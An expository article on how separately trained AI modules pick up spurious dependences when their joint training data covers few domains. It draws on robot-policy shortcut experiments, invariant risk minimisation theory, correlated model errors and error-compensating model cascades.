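# Spurious Correlations Between Separately Trained Modules

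## Modules, links and domains

Many AI systems combine parts that different people trained at different times on different data. An engineer may attach a published image model and a published language model to a robot arm and train only the small part that connects them. A translation service may run one large network with a separate add-on for each language. This is cheaper than training everything together, and a team can replace one part without retraining the rest. A characteristic failure of this approach comes from a spurious correlation between separately trained modules, which is a dependence between parts that holds only in the settings where the data joining them was collected. Training can produce such a dependence when that data comes from only a few settings, and the system then goes wrong once the settings change.

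### Modules and how training changes them

A module is a part of a system with its own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a defined input and output. The values one module passes to another are the interface between them. In a neural network the interface is usually a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and people who build on it rarely know everything it encodes. For example, a vector that encodes the location of a cup on a table may also encode the camera's position.

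Training works by gradients. The network processes an example, a loss function measures how far the output is from the right answer, and the gradient gives, for each parameter, the change in loss that a small change in that parameter would cause. Each parameter then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the procedure repeats over many examples. In the simplest case, a classifier multiplies its inputs x by weights w, adds up the results and squashes the sum into a probability σ(w·x). For a correct label y of 0 or 1, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, give the gradient as

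(σ(w·x) − y) · x

The term in brackets is the error. The factor x makes each weight's change proportional to its input, so a weight whose input is always zero in the new data does not change.

Freezing a module means keeping its parameters fixed during training, though values still pass through it. A module is separately trained if its training left the other modules unchanged. Often it was also trained on different data. An adapter, which is a small trainable module inserted into a larger frozen network, counts as separately trained even though the frozen network's outputs influenced its training.

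*Modular Deep Learning*, a survey by Pfeiffer, Ruder, Vulić and Ponti (2023), supplies the usual vocabulary for modular systems. It classifies them by computation, routing, aggregation and training. Computation is what a module consists of, which may be a whole network, one layer, or a small change to the weights of a shared network. Routing is the choice of modules for a given input. A person can fix this choice in advance (a Swahili module and a dialogue module for a Swahili chatbot), or a trainable gate, or router, can make it. Aggregation is how the modules' outputs are combined, for instance by taking a weighted average or by feeding one module's output into the next. In the survey's notation, a routing function assigns each module j a score α_j, module j turns the input into h_j, and an aggregation function g turns all the scores and all the h_j into the output y. Training can be joint,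 sequential as new tasks arrive, or post hoc, with modules added to a network that is already complete and frozen. According to the survey, post-hoc addition was the most common arrangement among leading models in 2023.

The training dimension matters most for spurious correlations. In a typical mixture-of-experts language model, the experts (specialised modules that run only for some inputs) and their gate are trained together from random starting values, so the system is modular but has no separately trained modules. In a post-hoc system, the routing and aggregation parts can have their own parameters, which may be trained on a tiny fraction as much data as the modules were.

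### Two workshops

Suppose an engineer wants a robot arm that carries out typed instructions. She starts with a vision module pretrained on photographs and an instruction module pretrained on text. The vision module's output encodes where each object is and, as a by-product, the position of the camera. The instruction module's output encodes the requested task. She freezes both modules and trains a connecting part that receives their output vectors and produces arm movements, using demonstrations from two workshops. Both workshops have a cup, a screwdriver, a shelf and a drawer, but the camera position and the task differ between them.

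| | "Put the cup on the shelf" | "Put the screwdriver in the drawer" |
|---|---|---|
| Camera on the left | North workshop | No data |
| Camera overhead | No data | South workshop |

A link is a learned dependence of one module, or of the part that joins modules, on another module's output. The connecting part needs a link to the task vector, and this link is stable because a request for the cup means the cup wherever the camera hangs. It needs a link to the object positions in the vision vector for the same reason. But it can also form a link to the trace of the camera position, because a left-hand camera always predicts the cup movement in the demonstrations. This link is spurious and fails when someone in the north workshop asks for the screwdriver.

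A simplified version of the example shows that the training loss cannot distinguish the stable link from the spurious one. The connecting part has two inputs, c for the camera trace and t for the task, and outputs the probability of the cup movement. In the north workshop c = t = 1, and in the south c = t = −1. Since c and t are equal in every demonstration, the formula above changes their weights by equal amounts at every step, and weights that start at zero stay equal. If someone then asks for the screwdriver under the left-hand camera, c = 1 and t = −1, so the two contributions cancel and the output is 0.5. If the camera trace is twice as large as the task signal (c = ±2), its weight also grows twice as fast. The camera then contributes four times as much to the sum as the instruction, and the arm reaches for the cup. New demonstrations from the same two workshops would not reveal the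 problem, because c and t agree there too.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, ran an experiment very similar to this on a real robot arm. They took π0, a pretrained policy that maps camera images and instructions to movements, and fine-tuned it on one task filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they asked for the second task from viewpoint A, the policy carried out the first. Its success rate on unfamiliar pairings of task and viewpoint was 0.2, and it scored 0.6 on their measure of the tendency to do the wrong task because of the viewpoint, where 0 means no such tendency. They report the same pattern in simulation for three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot episodes from independently collected datasets. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three reached for a can of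 coke, which belongs to a task from a different dataset in the pool. The data in these experiments is structured like the data in the workshops example, but π0 is one pretrained policy and not a pair of modules trained separately.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) found that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent relied on spurious features even in tasks easy enough that one would expect the classifiers to succeed without them.

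*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a formal version of the distinction. A model is potentially vulnerable when its input splits into two components, one whose distribution given the label is the same in training and testing, and one whose distribution given the label changes. For links, the interface values can replace the input in this definition. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the conditions of use. If both workshops always kept the same cameras and tasks, the camera link would never cause an error, and no test under those conditions could provide evidence against it.

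Researchers study the problem under several names. Xing and colleagues call it shortcut learning. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which discusses production systems, uses "entanglement" for the way a change in one input signal alters the use of all the others, and "correction cascades" for models stacked on other models' outputs. Ruder and colleagues describe the problem as generalisation to new combinations, and other work calls it co-adaptation. The terms only partly overlap. Entanglement includes harmless dependences, while "new combinations" describes when the failure occurs without specifying its cause.

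### Domains, coverage and shift

Each workshop in the example is a domain, a set of data gathered under shared conditions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets, defines a domain d as a fixed probability distribution P_d over inputs and labels, and treats the training data as a mixture of domains with weights q_d. Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data in use, is then a change in the mixture. Either the domains in use are absent from training (a new hospital), or they were all present but in different proportions (a demographic group that was rare in training and is common in use).

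The request for the screwdriver under the left-hand camera is a shift in the form of an unseen combination, since the camera position and the task both occurred in training but never together. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) similarly distinguishes between attributes that correlate in training but not in testing, values that are rare in training, and values that are missing from it. A third camera on the right-hand wall would be a missing value, and the arm might fail there from lack of experience rather than because of a spurious link. Experiments on this subject are hard to interpret largely because all these failures lower accuracy, which makes them difficult to tell apart.

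Domain coverage is the number of domains, and of combinations of conditions, in the training data. Adding examples does not necessarily increase it. The tumour dataset in WILDS has 455,954 tissue-slide images from 5 hospitals, while the wildlife dataset has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras. More slides from the same five hospitals would enlarge the tumour dataset without increasing its coverage. In the workshops, ten thousand more demonstrations of the same two kinds would leave the same two cells of the table empty. The empty cells and the number of filled ones determine how strong the spurious link can become.

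Low coverage does not always lead to failure. Koh and colleagues found substantially lower accuracy out of distribution on every dataset in the benchmark, but they had selected the datasets for showing such a drop. They also list datasets whose shifts cause no such drop, including a set of driving images from different locations. Whether a shift lowers accuracy depends on what the trained system relies on, so the number of domains alone is not enough to predict it.

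### Where links form

Two modules trained separately can become correlated when they process the same joint data. The correlation is between their outputs, not their parameters. In the north workshop, the people who collected the demonstrations always paired a left-hand camera with the cup, so the vision vector always contains the trace of that camera while the task vector always encodes the cup. A link can then form wherever trainable parameters receive those outputs.

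Spurious correlations can arise when a module is trained on top of a frozen earlier one. The survey describes a common recipe for carrying a skill from one language to another. Engineers first train separate adapters for the source and target languages on unlabelled text. They then insert the source-language adapter into the network, freeze it, and train a task adapter on top of it with labelled source-language examples. To work in the target language, they swap the language adapter and keep the task adapter. This makes it possible to parse sentences in Guaraní, which lacks annotated parsing data. Ruder and colleagues write that the recipe effectively disentangles language from task. But the task adapter, as described, trains on the outputs of a single language adapter, and labelled data in one language is not enough to tell whether it has fitted the task or the peculiarities of that adapter.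 Sculley and colleagues had earlier noted the same hazard in production systems, where a model that uses a miscalibrated signal probably fits the miscalibration and then performs worse when someone repairs the signal.

Links also form in a part that joins finished modules, as in the workshops. Flamingo, an example from a shorter summary of *Modular Deep Learning* by the same team, keeps a pretrained vision model and a pretrained language model frozen and trains new adapter layers that condition the language side on the images. Links form the same way in a gate that chooses among separately trained experts. However broadly the large modules were trained, the joining part can learn how they go together only from the joint data.

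The remaining source is common ancestry, which requires no joint data. Two modules built on the same base model, or trained on overlapping data, can share a quirk and fail on the same inputs. Salman and colleagues created such a quirk by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection. They trained a base model on these pictures, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer on other datasets that contained no squares. A yellow square still caused misclassifications on every new task they report. Based on the gradient formula, this is probably because training doesn't change the weights that respond to a feature if the new data never contains it. Quirks that nobody had added also survived. Models pretrained on ordinary ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, remained sensitive to a chain-link pattern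 that is associated with fences in ImageNet, while models trained only on CIFAR-10 were not sensitive to it.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more hopeful. They also find that fine-tuned models inherit biases from their base model, but that relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data correct them, often with negligible loss of performance. The yellow-square experiments indicate that this remedy depends on how much of the network is trained. When Salman and colleagues scattered squares evenly across the classes of the new dataset, full fine-tuning removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it. Adapters fall somewhere between the two, but a design that keeps the base frozen rules out full fine-tuning.

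Shared errors are also common among models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after the regression accounted for those factors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models make more similar errors. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI,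 Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions, and lists overlapping training data as one of several possible causes.

The figures should be discounted somewhat. Comparing models with random choice can exaggerate how related their errors are, because independent models will also tend to choose the same tempting wrong answer, and in the forecasting study some answers had probably leaked into the training data. All three works also compare complete models that never exchange values, so they document shared errors rather than links. Shared errors matter in a modular system because a part that combines several modules may treat their agreement as independent evidence. Sculley and colleagues point out that combinations of models often work well because the components' errors are uncorrelated, and that improving one component can therefore make the whole less accurate if its remaining errors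 overlap more with those of the others.

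## Why few domains make unrelated things look linked

### Counting coincidences

Suppose a system has ten modules, and each module's output reflects one binary property of the place where the data was collected. For a vision module, this could be whether the camera is left-hand or overhead, and for a speech module, whether the room is quiet or noisy. Each property is fixed within a domain, but across domains it takes either value with equal probability, independently of the other nine. Any correlation between two of these properties is therefore spurious.

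Ten modules form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Two properties match in a given domain with probability 1/2, so they match in all D domains with probability (1/2)^D. They differ in all D domains with the same probability, and a part that joins the modules can exploit constant disagreement as easily as constant agreement. The expected number of pairs that look perfectly linked is therefore

45 × 2 × (1/2)^D = 45 / 2^(D − 1)

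With only two domains, as in the two workshops, half of the 45 pairs look perfectly linked. That number falls to about 5.6 pairs with 4 domains and about 0.02 with 12.

The formula does not depend on the number of examples. A million demonstrations from one domain repeat the same ten values, so they count as a single toss of each coin. Extra examples do help with anything that varies within a domain, such as the position of a cup on the table.

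Features of real domains don't vary as independently as coin flips. A workshop that buys an overhead camera, for example, may also buy brighter lamps. Such links make coincidences more common than the formula predicts. Training can also exploit an imperfect match. In 12 domains, the expected number of pairs that match in at least 11, or differ in at least 11, is about 0.29, thirteen times the expected number of perfect coincidences. However, the number of domains needed grows slowly with the number of modules. A hundred modules form 4,950 pairs, and 14 domains are enough to bring the expected number of perfect coincidences below one.

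### A model of two sub-datasets

The coin example treats every property as fixed within a domain. Xing and colleagues, whose robot followed the camera viewpoint instead of the instruction, analyse the more general case in which properties also vary within each domain. They divide what a robot observes into task-relevant factors u, such as the instruction and the object's position, and task-irrelevant factors v, such as the viewpoint and the background. The training data is an equal mixture of domains, which they call sub-datasets. They assume that u and v are independent within each domain, and their formulas cover two domains.

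Entropy, written H, measures in bits how uncertain a value is. A factor with n equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ n, so one possible value gives 0 bits, four give 2 bits and sixteen give 4. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits by which knowing v reduces the uncertainty about u. Xing and colleagues measure the spurious correlation by the normalised version,

Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

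which is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

Suppose the two sub-datasets have no viewpoint and no task in common. To specify a task, one needs one bit for the sub-dataset and then the average entropy within it, so H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2, and the same holds for v. A viewpoint reveals the sub-dataset, which is one bit of information about the task. It reveals nothing more, because the factors are independent inside each sub-dataset, so I(u, v) = 1. If C stands for the sum of the four entropies H(u₁), H(u₂), H(v₁) and H(v₂), the formula becomes

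Ī = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4)

| Equally likely values of each factor in each sub-dataset | C (bits) | Ī | Uncertainty about the task once the viewpoint is known (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 16 | 16 | 1/5 | 4 |

Adding more tasks to each sub-dataset makes the spurious link less useful but doesn't remove it. The mutual information between viewpoint and task is one bit in every row. With sixteen tasks in each sub-dataset, knowing the viewpoint still narrows the thirty-two tasks to sixteen, but a policy that guessed the task from the viewpoint alone would be right only one time in sixteen.

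C adds up the diversity of tasks and the diversity of viewpoints, so the formula does not distinguish between them, although the difference matters in practice. Sixteen viewpoints and a single task in each sub-dataset also give C = 8 and Ī = 1/3, but every viewpoint still determines the task, so a policy can ignore the instruction without being penalised in training. The last column of the table is a better guide to whether training will penalise this shortcut.

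Overlap between the sub-datasets can remove the correlation entirely. Let S be the total probability of the values that occur in both sub-datasets, summed over both factors and both sub-datasets, so that S runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 4 (everything shared). Xing and colleagues derive the bound

Ī ≤ (4 − S) / (C + 4 − S)

which falls to 0 at full overlap. Their proof works only if each shared value is equally frequent in both sub-datasets, a condition that the proposition does not state. Suppose both workshops use both cameras and both tasks, but the north workshop uses the left-hand camera 90% of the time and asks for the cup 90% of the time, while the south does each 10% of the time. Every value is shared, so S = 4, yet Ī is 0.32. Overlap has to be balanced as well as present.

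### Robot data and robot experiments

Xing and colleagues then measured how closely real data resembles the bad case. They took 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, used pretrained networks to convert each instruction and the first image of each episode into vectors, and compared the distances between vectors. Images and instructions within each sub-dataset were far less varied than in common collections of photographs and captions. Even DROID, a robot dataset built for diversity, was less varied by several orders of magnitude. Most sub-datasets had fewer than ten distinct tasks. Of the 182,158 tasks, 165 occurred in more than one sub-dataset, and only 3.7% of the pairs of sub-datasets shared a task.

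Some sub-datasets contained several domains under one name. In one from Berkeley, the background changed over time as people moved around, and those changes coincided with changes of task. The formula assumes independence within a sub-dataset, so it underestimates the true correlation there.

The experiments testing the theory used LIBERO, a simulation benchmark in which a robot arm moves a bowl onto a red plate. The ten tasks differ in the bowl's starting position and the matching instruction. Each training set combined two sub-datasets, each with its own range of camera angles and set of bowl positions, and the test paired each range of angles with the other sub-dataset's positions. Three policies were trained, none of them assembled from separately trained modules: Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction; MiniVLA, a small model that takes images and text; and the pretrained π0.

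Wider ranges of viewpoints within each sub-dataset, smaller distances between the two ranges, and more bowl positions all reduced the shortcut, except that more bowl positions did not help Diffusion Policy, probably because without an instruction it had few other cues to what was relevant. All three policies went from complete reliance on the viewpoint, with no successes on swapped pairings, to some successes. The shortcut disappeared before the successes began, so a policy can stop following the wrong cue while it is still unable to do the task. We can't infer much about typical systems from the sizes of these effects, since Xing and colleagues deliberately chose camera settings around the point where each policy's behaviour changed. Widening a range around a fixed centre also brings the two ranges closer together, so the experiment with wider ranges doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

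Variety in one factor helps only if it is not tied to the other. In one experiment, MiniVLA's success on swapped pairings dropped to zero when the number of viewpoints increased from 2 to 10 because each task was given its own viewpoint. The mathematical model accounts for this drop, since Ī is about 0.46 when five tasks share each of two viewpoints, but 1 when each of ten tasks has its own.

The real-robot test used 20 demonstrations for each of its two tasks. Both target objects were always on the table, so the robot could not identify the task from which objects were present. Xing and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first added demonstrations of a third task filmed from both viewpoints. The second used an image generator to redraw each training image from the other camera's viewpoint. Human evaluators watched the videos and scored each trial 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous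 one and 0 for none.

| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success rate on swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| One task per viewpoint | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third task filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The first remedy helped even though the two swapped pairings were still missing from the training data. Each viewpoint now occurred with two tasks, so a policy that ignored the instruction would often have done the wrong task during training. If all the demonstrations were equally frequent within each viewpoint, Ī would fall from 1 to 0.4. The generated images filled in the missing pairings but helped less, perhaps because they were imperfect copies of what the camera would have recorded. With ten trials per condition, the difference between the two remedies is uncertain.

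In a further experiment, Xing and colleagues tied each object to a viewpoint and a background, then cut objects out of the training images and pasted them into the other scene. This reduced reliance on the shortcut in simulation and on the real arm. They did not evaluate whether the robot also completed tasks more often, and they have not tried either kind of augmentation on the full Open X-Embodiment dataset.

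### Why training favours the easier cue

When a spurious cue and a stable one can reduce the training loss equally well, as in the two workshops, gradient descent favors the one that lowers the loss sooner. This depends partly on scale, as with the camera trace that was twice as large as the task signal. Xing and colleagues show that in a linear model with squared-error loss, the gradient for each factor's weight at the start of training is proportional to the covariance between that factor and the target. Moving the two sub-datasets t times further apart in one factor makes that covariance, and so the first step, about t times larger. In Open X-Embodiment, the images from different sub-datasets lie further apart than the instructions, many of which describe similar pick-and-place tasks, and Xing and colleagues suggest that this is why the policies follow the images. The calculation covers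 only the first step of a linear model, so it supports this explanation but does not prove it for large networks.

A cue's complexity also affects whether a network uses it. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler cue. They built images by stacking a handwritten digit on a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half gave the label. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their output. In synthetic data, networks relied on a simple cue even when it was less accurate than the complex ones. The simple cue was pure noise for 10% of the examples, which limits a classifier that uses it alone to 95% accuracy, while the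 complex cues allowed 100%. Neither adversarial training nor averaging several networks solved the problem.

The result may not be absolute. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the stacked images and reports that some networks can be found that do use the photograph. Networks can therefore use the harder cue, although ordinary training tends to produce ones that don't.

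Robot policies face a similar choice between the scene and the instruction. Many of them attach a new part that generates movements, called an action expert, to a pretrained model of images and text. *APT* (2026) gives a short derivation of what happens when the image nearly determines the instruction. Suppose the uncertainty about the instruction given the image, H(instruction | image), is at most ε. The instruction can't supply more information about the action than it contains itself, so

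H(action | image) − H(action | image, instruction) ≤ H(instruction | image) ≤ ε

The two entropies on the left are the lowest losses a policy can reach without and with the instruction, so a policy can ignore the instruction and have a training loss at most ε above the minimum. *APT* argues that gradient descent from a randomly initialised action expert will move towards such a policy because it is simpler. The proof does not cover this claim, but the bound explains why the training loss does little to prevent it. In the table for the two sub-datasets, the last column gives ε if viewpoint is all the image reveals about the task, and ε is zero when each viewpoint has one task.

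The outcome depends on the model as well as the data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the LIBERO viewpoint test with more models. When the viewpoints differed most, π0 succeeded in 70% of trials on known pairings and 0% on swapped ones, where it attempted the wrong task 99% of the time. SmolVLA, a smaller policy whose pretrained vision-language model stays frozen while the action expert trains, never took the shortcut on the same data, but it still succeeded in only 10% of the swapped trials. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language model with another generally made the shortcut worse, and the one used in π0 made it worst. In each model they examined, the picture pushed the action towards the wrong task in early layers. Gerigk and colleagues traced the difference between models to how far the instruction corrected this in later layers.

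On a real robot arm, SmolVLA also followed the wrong cue in 27.5% of swapped trials when the colour of a cup and the background both pointed to the same task.

### Why test accuracy on known domains is uninformative

Engineers normally test a system on examples set aside at random from the training data, and the spurious link holds in those too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different predictors that do equally well on such a test. It reports that predictors trained identically except for the random seed could have the same test accuracy but behave differently under conditions outside the training data, with examples from image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records.

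Underspecification differs from the problem in which a spurious cue improves accuracy on the known domains. For instance, doctors often mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, and a classifier trained on photographs of lesions can use the ink to infer the doctor's judgement. Removing the ink then lowers test accuracy. In an underspecified problem, a predictor that uses only stable cues would score just as well as one that uses the spurious cue, so test accuracy can't be used to choose between them.

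In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad trained a network on collages of four small images, each of which indicated the label. They then tested it on collages in which only one of the four was still informative. The network scored about 99% when the informative image was the handwritten digit and about 50%, no better than guessing, when it was any of the others. Its accuracy on collages like those it was trained on would not have revealed this difference. Teney and colleagues conclude that accuracy on known domains cannot identify the model that will work elsewhere, unless one adds assumptions about which cues are stable.

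Gerigk and colleagues trained two versions of π0 on the same demonstrations. One had an extra training signal that kept altering the visual representation, so that the representation was a less reliable guide to the task. That version succeeded 69% of the time on known pairings, compared with 70% for the ordinary version, and 48% of the time on swapped pairings, compared with 0%.

Holding back a whole domain for testing is better, but it detects a spurious link only if the link breaks in that domain. In the coin example, each additional domain has an even chance of exposing a given coincidence. Testing each module separately does not help, because the link is in how the modules are used together.

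### How many domains a learner needs

The count of coincidences covered only pairs of properties. A trained part can also add up many properties with different weights, which gives it far more ways to find a pattern that holds in every domain. Some researchers try to exclude such patterns through the training objective. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed looking for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is best in every domain (called an "environment" in this literature). The hope is that only stable cues meet this condition.

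Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when this succeeds in a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1. Some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment. A further d_e features, the environmental ones, have an average of y·μ_e, where the vector μ_e changes from one environment to the next. The learner sees a linear mixture of all the features, with unlimited examples from each of E environments. Under mild technical conditions, the predictor that uses only the stable features is the best solution of the objective if and only if

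E > d_e

With ten environmental features, one needs at least eleven environments, and no number of examples makes up for a missing one.

With few environments, there are too few equations to rule out a misleading predictor. Within environment e, a weighted sum of the environmental features, with weights p, has mean y(p·μ_e) and some variance σ_e². The best classifier multiplies this sum by twice the ratio (p·μ_e)/σ_e². If the ratio is the same in every environment, so is the best classifier, and the sum looks like a stable cue. Each environment adds one equation that p must satisfy, and p has d_e adjustable entries. A solution exists if there are at most d_e environments and the vectors μ_e are linearly independent. A predictor that adds this sum to the stable features has a lower training loss than one that uses the stable features alone, so it does better on the objective.

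For a hundred properties, 14 domains are enough to bring the expected number of coincidences between pairs below one, but invariant risk minimisation needs 101 domains in this model. An interface vector with hundreds of numbers may contain many directions that vary by domain, although nobody knows how many of these directions matter in a typical system.

The condition is specific to linear mixtures and to this objective and similar ones. For non-linear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictor looks almost perfectly invariant in training but relies on environmental features in any environment sufficiently unlike the training ones. They do not prove that training will find it. Other methods can need fewer environments. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) studies a related model and shows that ordinary training can also fail when there are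 no more environments than spurious dimensions. The paper's algorithm needs a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions. The algorithm divides the environments into groups and, in each round, keeps only the directions whose variation, given the label, is the same across a new group. As in the coin example, a direction that matches by accident in one group is unlikely to match again in the next. The guarantee depends on the spurious features varying randomly enough between environments.

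*Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that two environments were often sufficient in its experiments, although its theorem requires many more. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a problem in which two environments contain all the information needed to identify the stable cue, but a practical form of invariant risk minimization still fails. The number of domains limits what a learner can find out, but its success also depends on the training method.

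### Whether more data is enough

Many researchers expect such confusions to fade as training data grows. The coin example partly supports this, since each new domain halves the expected number of perfect coincidences. A more general argument is that a stable relation explains many situations at once, whereas a spurious one needs more and more exceptions as the data becomes more varied. A large model trained to fit all the data should eventually discard the spurious relation. A model can also learn from text that a relation is a coincidence, without observing the case that breaks it.

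Robotics offers some evidence for this view. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that about 32 environments with a different object in each were generally enough to train a policy that worked in new environments with new objects. Beyond 16 environments, more objects per environment brought no gain. With a different object in each environment, the environment and the object are perfectly correlated, so Ī would be 1 by the measure of Xing and colleagues. This correlation was probably harmless because, unlike in the MiniVLA experiment with ten viewpoints, knowing the environment did not reveal which movement was right.

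The main reply is that more data is not necessarily more varied data, as indicated by the shortcuts that policies learned from the very large Open X-Embodiment pool. Xing and colleagues argue that adding more data with the same fragmented structure can even make generalisation worse. Newer policies also rely on shortcuts. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recombined familiar instructions and scenes and found, for instance, policies that reached for the object at the top regardless of the colour specified in the instruction.

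A second reply is that the data may not record some causes. Suppose wet cups need a firmer grip, but a robot cannot sense whether a cup is wet. In the north workshop 10% of cups are wet, and in the south 90%. With equal data from both, training fits the grip to a mixture in which half the cups are wet. Adding ten more workshops like the northern one lowers that share to about 17%, so the robot gets worse in the south even though it has lost no data from there. More workshops cannot fix this, but a moisture sensor or a label identifying the workshop could. The argument is weaker if the images contain a clue, such as a shine on the cup, because a large network might learn to use it.

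These replies are directed at the claim that variety comes automatically with size, and they leave the case for varied data largely intact. In a modular system, it is the joint data that has to be varied, although broad earlier training of a module can sometimes help. Gerigk and colleagues compared SmolVLA with a pretrained action expert to the same design with a randomly initialised one, using a simulated block-placing task where the background gave away the instruction. The pretrained version never took the shortcut, while the other took it in every swapped trial. Broad earlier training protected that model but not π0 or its successor π0.5, which had also been pretrained on robot data and followed the background every time.

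## When one module learns another module's errors

Engineers often train one model on the outputs of an earlier, finished model. If the earlier model makes consistent errors, the later one learns to compensate for them because doing so lowers its training loss. This compensation is a spurious link between the two models. It works as long as the earlier model keeps making the same errors, but it causes errors once someone replaces that model or new data changes how it errs.

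### A distance estimator and a braking model

Suppose a car's distance estimator reads 10% short, so that an obstacle 45 m away gives a reading of 40.5 m. An engineer freezes the estimator and trains a braking model on its readings and on recordings of good drivers. At the car's speed, it needs 45 m to stop, so the drivers brake 45 m before the obstacle. The braking model never receives the true distance, so it learns to brake when the reading falls to 40.5 m, which is correct for this estimator.

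Another team then delivers an accurate estimator. The braking model still starts braking at a reading of 40.5 m, which is now 4.5 m too late. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered, so the car reaches the obstacle at √0.1, or about 32%, of its original speed. A car travelling at 72 km/h before braking would hit the obstacle at about 23 km/h.

| Estimator | Reading as a share of true distance | Braking model | True distance at which braking starts |
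|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | As first trained | 45 m |
| New | 100% | As first trained | 40.5 m |
| Old, in rain | 80% | As first trained | 50.6 m |
| New | 100% | Retrained | 45 m |

In the rain nobody has replaced anything, but the compensation is wrong there too, because the estimator's error has changed.

As in the workshops, more data of the same kind would not remove the spurious link. The training data would need readings with different errors, for instance from several estimators. But this can make some cars brake earlier than they need to. If half the cars' estimators read 10% short, half read accurately, and the braking model cannot tell which is which, the only safe rule is to brake at a reading of 45 m. Cars with the old estimator, which reads short, then brake at an actual distance of 50 m.

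### Early accounts and a measured case

Sculley and colleagues described how such chains grow. A team with a model for one problem needs to solve a slightly different one, so it trains a second model to correct the first model's output, and later perhaps a third to correct the second. This can lead to an "improvement deadlock", in which improving any single component makes the whole system worse. Other teams may also use a model's output without its owner's knowledge, so the owner cannot predict what an update will break. Sculley and colleagues drew on experience with production systems at Google and did not report measurements.

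*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured the effect of correcting single components in an image-captioning system. A visual detector lists words for what is in the image. A language model, which has no access to the image, turns the words into 500 likely captions, and a reranker chooses one. The system's builders had trained each component separately on the same image collection. Nushi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to correct one component's output, ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and had workers rate the captions for 1,000 images.

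| Component output corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, all corrections | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The designers had expected improvements to the detector to help most, but the reranker mattered more. It is hard to attribute a faulty caption to a single component. One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the image. The detector had listed the word with a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. Correcting the detector's output could also make a caption worse. When workers removed a wrongly detected computer from the word list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the language model gave such a bear a low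 probability and wrote about a person instead.

The totals are less dramatic than these examples. The loss from correcting activities is about seven captions in 1,000, which could be chance. The gains from correcting the three components separately add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting all of them together. Nushi and colleagues warn that a component tuned to suppress an earlier component's errors may fail when someone fixes those errors. In the teddy bear example, however, the language model could not use a correct word list because of its own limits, and it might have failed the same way if the list had been correct from the start.

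### What retraining can repair

Let L(w∘v) be the expected loss of a system in which a later model w receives the outputs of an earlier model v. An engineer replaces v with v′, and w′ is the later model after retraining on the outputs of v′. The change in loss from the replacement alone is then

L(w∘v′) − L(w∘v) = [L(w∘v′) − L(w′∘v′)] + [L(w′∘v′) − L(w∘v)]

The first bracket measures the harm from leaving the later model unchanged. This harm comes from distribution shift at the interface, and retraining removes it. Distribution shift cannot explain the second bracket, because w′ has already trained on the new outputs. In the braking example, the second bracket is zero because readings of 0.9d and d contain the same information about the distance d, and the braking model can learn to use either.

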